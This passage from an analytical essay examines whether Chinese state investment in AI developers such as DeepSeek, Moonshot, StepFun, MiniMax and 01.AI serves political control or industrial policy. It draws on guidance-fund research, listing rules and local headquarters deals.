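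Officials appear to have influenced one of DeepSeek's most important technical decisions well before the state bought any of its shares. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that, after DeepSeek released its R1 model that January, Chinese authorities encouraged it to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. Persistent technical problems delayed the model, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training while using Huawei's to run the finished model. The report relies on unnamed sources and describes encouragement, not an order.

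DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai, and CITIC Securities, one of its new investors, is arranging the share sale. The stock exchange must approve the application and the securities regulator must register it, so either could stop the listing. The national AI fund has 0.39% of the votes, too few to stop it.

### The order to dismantle red-chip structures

A regulatory change in 2026 allows a rough test of the two explanations, because it affected companies with different amounts of state money. Early in the year, China's securities regulator said it had instructed some companies to dismantle their red-chip structures. The change was abrupt, since about a fifth of the 131 Hong Kong listings that China approved in 2025 had involved offshore holdings, mostly red-chip structures, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026).

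StepFun complied quickly and became a mainland joint-stock company in April. Two people with knowledge of the decision told Reuters that StepFun considered an onshore structure more appropriate because the company was heavily backed by state capital. When Reuters reported StepFun's plans, Moonshot was still weighing whether it needed to restructure. Osawa reported that Moonshot later overhauled its structure in response to the regulators' new rules. It filed for a Hong Kong listing in September. MiniMax kept its Cayman parent.

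The sequence could reflect either state ownership or the timing of each company's listing. StepFun's own explanation refers to its state investors, and MiniMax, where state funds hold only a few per cent, made no change, which fits the control view. But a company that needs approval soon has good reason to comply first, whoever its shareholders are. StepFun hoped to file by the end of June, while Moonshot expected to begin later in the year and could wait. MiniMax had already listed in January, before the regulator announced the policy.

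In Moonshot's case, the main pressure seems to have come from the regulator, which owned none of the company but could withhold approval for its listing. Moonshot reportedly sought more state-backed investors in the hope of getting that approval. If so, the state's existing power over the company helped bring in state money. Moving onshore also makes it easier for mainland funds, including state funds, to buy shares in the main company. A rise in state ownership after such a restructuring could therefore be a result of state control rather than its cause.

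StepFun's move is also the closest to a documented case of a state shareholder changing a decision by one of the five companies, but the evidence is thin. Reuters did not name its sources, StepFun did not comment, and the sources described the company's view of what was appropriate, not a demand from an investor. No published account identifies a vote, veto or request by a state shareholder that changed a product, a research plan or an appointment at MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Baichuan or 01.AI. StepFun's reported suspension of its listing in December followed the fall of Shanghai's Party secretary and a wider regulatory review, so that pressure again came from outside the company's shareholders.

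The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that state shareholders have no influence. Board minutes and most shareholders' agreements are private, and a founder who expects an investor to object to a plan may drop it first. A prospectus that listed a state investor's vetoes, or a dispute that reached a court, would be stronger evidence of whether they have influence.

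## The case that state money is mainly industrial policy

On the rival view, Chinese governments have little interest in running the AI companies they invest in. They buy in to build an industry, bring jobs and tax revenue to their own cities and replace the foreign capital that has left. Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, makes the fullest recent case for this reading of the AI boom. Wei, Ang and Jia (2023), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, and Luong and colleagues also treat government guidance funds as a tool for catching up in technology. None of these writers, including Wang, claims that the funds are free of politics.

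Officials also describe their aims as industrial. The head of a development zone in Hohhot, in northern China, said the goal of a new fund partnership was to develop industries suited to local resources, according to Yicai Global's *VC Firms, Local Government Funds Ally to Back Chinese Tech Startups* (2026). Some rules also limit officials' role in choosing investments. Under Fujian province's fund rules, *福建省省级政府投资基金管理办法* (2025), government departments generally take no part in investment decisions and do not name projects for a fund to back.

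In practice, though, officials have often helped decide what guidance funds invest in. Luong and colleagues cite a 2019 report by the data firm Zero2IPO, which found that finance departments or state-asset regulators had the final say on investments at 29% of guidance funds and sat on the investment committee at 25%. These figures are better evidence of state control over funds than over start-ups, because approving an investment does not in itself give an official a say in how the company is run afterwards.

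### What a city asks for

When a city's guidance fund agrees to put money into a sub-fund, the city usually sets a reinvestment requirement, which is the share of the sub-fund's money that must be invested locally. Luong and colleagues cite a consultant who reviewed more than 60 local funds in 2017. Many required 50% and some 40%, down from about 70% a few years earlier.

In a city with few AI companies, the fund manager may have to persuade a company from elsewhere to open an office or factory there, or stretch the definition of an AI project. The city gets jobs and tax revenue in return for the investment, and can make further funding depend on the results. In *厦门市运用政府投资基金赋能产业链发展的若干措施* (2025), Xiamen's government announced that it would rank the investment firms managing its 5-billion-yuan supply-chain fund, which covers AI, partly by the projects they bring to the city. The ranking is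 a main basis for deciding which firms receive the next instalment.

A city that invests in a company directly can write such conditions into the deal. The best-documented case among the five companies is 01.AI, which signed an agreement with Hangzhou and the city's Linping district on 28 October 2026. The company started in Beijing and had already set up local AI bases in Neijiang and Wuhan, 智东西 reported. In return for hundreds of millions of yuan from city and district investors, 01.AI will move its headquarters to Linping and build a base there to help businesses adopt AI, according to TechNode.

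Linping is a manufacturing district with more than 180 billion yuan of annual industrial output, and its officials want 01.AI to attract other companies. 杭州网's *零一万物落地临平，一场“万物生长”的开始* (2026) reported that Linping and 01.AI might set up a joint fund, mainly for companies established in the district. Six days later 杭州日报's *“牵手”零一万物总部项目 临平走出AI产业融合新路径* (2026) described the fund as a firm plan. The district also has a 400-million-yuan computing fund and offers companies up to 3 million yuan towards developing large models, plus up to 2 million yuan a year in vouchers for computing power.

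The public record does not show how much of this support 01.AI will receive, or whether it must meet targets for jobs, taxes or local spending. The deal is therefore a documented exchange of money for a headquarters, with no known reinvestment ratio. 01.AI also had some bargaining power. Kai-Fu Lee told 潮新闻 (*李开复的AI新战场，为何是杭州？*, 2026) that Hangzhou was the only city to produce a complete plan within a month, and that he wanted a supportive city before a stock-market listing he hopes for in 2027.

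The choice of 01.AI also fits industrial policy better than an attempt at control. The company closed its public model platform to trials and outside developers in September, TechNode reported, and now adapts models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for business customers. Owning part of it would give a government little hold on China's most advanced models, but might benefit a district full of factories a good deal.

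Other cities have competed for Zhipu in the same way. In March 2025 it raised more than 1 billion yuan in a round that included two Hangzhou state investors, and said it would emphasise serving companies in the surrounding province and the Yangtze delta, Verdict reported. Huafa, a state conglomerate in the southern city of Zhuhai, invested 500 million yuan the same month, according to The Standard's *US blacklisted Zhipu AI gets fresh funding from Chinese state firm*. A development zone in Chengdu then added 300 million yuan. That deal included a regional model for Sichuan province, and a training centre and research facility in the city, Verdict reported.

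### The January 2025 guidance

A company that moves from Beijing to Hangzhou brings jobs to Hangzhou but adds none to the country. The central government therefore has reason to dislike this contest between local governments, and in January 2025 the General Office of the State Council (2025) issued guidance to restrain it. The guidance bars governments from setting up investment funds to attract companies to their area, but only encourages them to reduce or drop reinvestment requirements.

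Hangzhou and Linping struck their deal with 01.AI almost 22 months later. Xiamen cited the guidance as the basis for its own measures but still rewarded managers who brought projects to the city. Neither necessarily broke the rule, which limits why a government may create a fund but doesn't address what it may ask of a company. But both suggest that local governments still want local benefits in return for their money, regardless of what the central government prefers.

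The General Office's guidance also told governments to tolerate normal investment risk and not to judge a fund by the profit or loss of a single project or year. It encouraged them to excuse managers who had followed the rules and done proper checks. Officials who fear blame for a loss tend to choose safe, mature companies or insist on redemption rights, so this instruction could matter as much to start-ups as the amount of money available. The problem remained a year later. *新规破解科创投资痛点* (张, 2026), a note from the rating agency Lianhe, still listed a focus on short-term returns, low tolerance for risk and look-alike investments among the funds' main faults.

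The General Office also called for more long-term investment from the national social security fund and from insurers. The social security fund is the largest government body behind Moonshot's Beijing company, and the insurer China Life is the largest clearly state-linked holder in MiniMax. Both therefore had a policy reason to invest that was unrelated to supervising chatbots, as well as the hope of a profit.

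### Where the money went

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, by Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), is the largest study of state investment in Chinese AI. SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford University, describes the study's data and results in *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*. The researchers combined three commercial databases covering 2000 to 2023 and identified 1,863 government venture funds. Because these funds often invest in other funds, the researchers traced their money through 6,514 intermediate funds, linking more than 90% of it to particular companies. They then compared these government investments with about 331,000 private venture investments.

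Government funds invested $912 billion over a decade, 23% of it in AI-related companies. That percentage is only a rough guide, since SCCEI counts 1.4 million such companies in one place and just over 9,000 in another. The geographical pattern is clearer, with private funds clustered in the rich coastal regions and government funds spread across the provinces, with an outsized presence in poorer ones. Rules requiring local funds to invest locally probably explain part of this. The pattern is what one would expect if governments were trying to create growth at home. It would be a poor way to gain control of the leading AI companies, which are mostly in a few large cities.

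Government funds also chose weaker AI companies, which had produced less software before the investment than those with private backers. By 2023 their software output had grown by 500%, faster than that of the privately backed companies, though their total output was still lower. This comparison does not prove that the money caused the growth, because fast growth is easier from a low base and a company with a government investor may also win government contracts.

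Both government and private funds had invested in 4,115 of the AI companies, and the government invested first in 71% of these cases. Beraja and colleagues interpret the government's investment as a signal that a company is worth considering, because a local government knows things about local companies that distant investors do not. In support, they found that private money was most likely to follow when a local government fund had invested directly in a company that had produced little software. A simpler explanation is that private investors expect a company with government backing to receive more government help. Under either explanation, state money attracts private money, which is the stated purpose of a guidance fund. SCCEI adds that it remains unclear whether the innovation is worth the cost.

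### How often the funds failed

Earlier research was much less favorable about the funds as a whole. Wei and colleagues used Zero2IPO's records up to 2021 and five interviews in Beijing. Of 1,849 guidance funds, 480 (26%) had reached their target size, and only 633 (34%) had made any investments. More than 61% were still raising money, so some would have done better later. Luong and colleagues had found a similar shortfall in early 2020.

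Wei and colleagues blame a shortage of good private partners and companies worth backing, the difficulty of judging a fund's performance, and the turnover of local leaders. In 2016 the city of Guiyang, in the poor inland province of Guizhou, helped launch a big-data fund meant to attract 100 to 150 billion yuan. The provincial leader who had championed the industry left for another post in July 2017. By 2021 the researchers could find no investments by the fund.

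These failures are evidence against the idea that the state is steadily buying up the technology industry. They are weaker evidence about the five companies, because the funds that succeeded were concentrated in rich coastal areas, and Shanghai, Hangzhou and Shenzhen have both money and companies to invest in.

### Impatient money

Wang argues that the funds' faults are part of how they build industries. Guidance funds are supposed to supply patient capital, money that can wait 15 or 20 years for a return. But local officials change posts every three to five years, so they prefer projects that show results before their next review. Reinvestment requirements push companies toward such projects too. Private fund managers also press for faster returns because they need to repay their own investors. By the time the money reaches a company, the 20-year horizon has often shrunk to three to five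 years.

She also argues that state priorities cause herding. When the central government names one, provinces and cities rewrite their funds' mandates to match, and private investors follow. After the industry ministry declared humanoid robots a priority in November 2023, more than 150 manufacturers entered the market within two years. In the first nine months of 2025, Chinese start-ups making robots and other AI with a physical body completed 610 funding rounds worth about 50 billion yuan. Companies had earlier rushed into language models in the same way. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 of them, about 40% of the world's total, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the contest a significant waste of computing power.

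Much of this money is lost, but Wang thinks it still builds an industry. Too many companies competing for the same customers drive down prices and spread the technology, and the survivors expand abroad with low costs. Her precedent is electric cars. About 500 ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019 and roughly 400 later closed, but in 2025 BYD overtook Tesla as the largest seller of battery-electric cars. In AI, competition among the model companies cut API prices by more than 90%, and Chinese models gained users overseas.

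The argument explains why a government might keep funding similar rival companies, which would be an odd way to seek control of any of them. It is less convincing about how much state investment achieved. Subsidies, tax breaks and easy licences drove the growth in electric cars, so that industry is a loose precedent for funds that buy shares. ChatGPT's release set off the rush into language models, and private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent joined with their own money. DeepSeek became a leading developer without any outside investor.

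### Direction without ownership

Critics can reply that choosing which industries receive money is itself a form of direction. The central government has tightened its control over that choice. *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）* (2026), issued in January by the planning agency and three ministries, requires each province to draw up a list of priority industries for its funds. Planning officials comment on the sectors a new fund intends to enter and later assess where it invested. Funds whose sectors do not fit must adjust and, in time, close. The rules also warn against following fashions, so the government is using further instructions to try to stop the herding that Wang describes.

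This power is real, because a founder who needs state money has a strong reason to build what is on the list. But it affects the industry as a whole. It can move companies from chatbots to factory software or robots without giving officials a say over what a particular company's model may answer or whom the company hires. Defenders of the industrial-policy view can therefore accept that the state has this power and still hold their view.

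The timing of the investments is harder to explain as industrial policy. Luong and colleagues cite a 2018 count in which about 74% of guidance-fund investments went to companies that were already expanding or mature, and only 6% to those at the earliest stage. The national AI fund's late purchases of DeepSeek and Moonshot shares fit this pattern. Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, gives PitchBook figures showing that state-linked investors made fewer than ten AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. Some of those deals must have helped young companies. But state funds have often invested in leading companies that private money had already made successful, and an industrial-policy motive alone does not explain why they needed to.

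State money is said to replace lost foreign capital, but the Chinese government now helps to keep American money out, even though tension between the two governments drove the original retreat. Lazarus reports that in late April 2026, after Meta bought the Chinese-founded start-up Manus, the planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American money without government clearance. The agency didn't need shares to decide who may own these companies, and that kind of decision is closer to control than to job creation.

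The two motives can also coexist, because "the state" is many investors. A district government may want a headquarters, while a ministry wants to know what is happening inside the country's most capable developer. 01.AI's deal with Linping looks like the first case, and the vote that the national AI fund kept at DeepSeek looks more like the second. Wei and colleagues' evidence of waste and idle funds supports the industrial-policy view, yet they call guidance funds a perfect illustration of "party-state capitalism", the term used by political scientists who see control as the motive. The January 2025 guidance likewise combines rules for professional management with a call to strengthen the Party's leadership.

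### What each view predicts

State investors whose main aim was industrial policy would likely spread small stakes across competing companies, tie the money to a place or a sector, and sell once a company could raise money on its own. Investors who mainly wanted control would more likely concentrate on the few most capable or politically sensitive companies, ask for board seats or vetoes, and keep their shares for as long as the company mattered.

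| Investor | Rival developers it has backed |
|---|---|
| Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment | MiniMax, StepFun |
| Hangzhou city and district investors | Zhipu, 01.AI |
| China Life and linked funds | MiniMax, StepFun, DeepSeek |
| National AI fund | DeepSeek, Moonshot |

Spreading money across rivals fits industrial policy better than a plan to run one national champion, because an owner with that plan would not fund the champion's competitors. It also fits an ordinary investor's wish to diversify. But it does not rule out a weaker kind of control, since a government that mainly wanted early warning of each developer's plans would also buy small stakes in all of them.

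The rights attached to the shares, and what happens to the shares later, would distinguish the two explanations better than the number of companies does. The General Office requires guidance funds to set an exit period and include the conditions for selling in their agreements. A fund that sells after a listing and moves the money to younger companies is serving industrial policy. MiniMax is already listed, so it offers the first chance among the five companies to see whether state funds do this, if they choose to disclose their sales.
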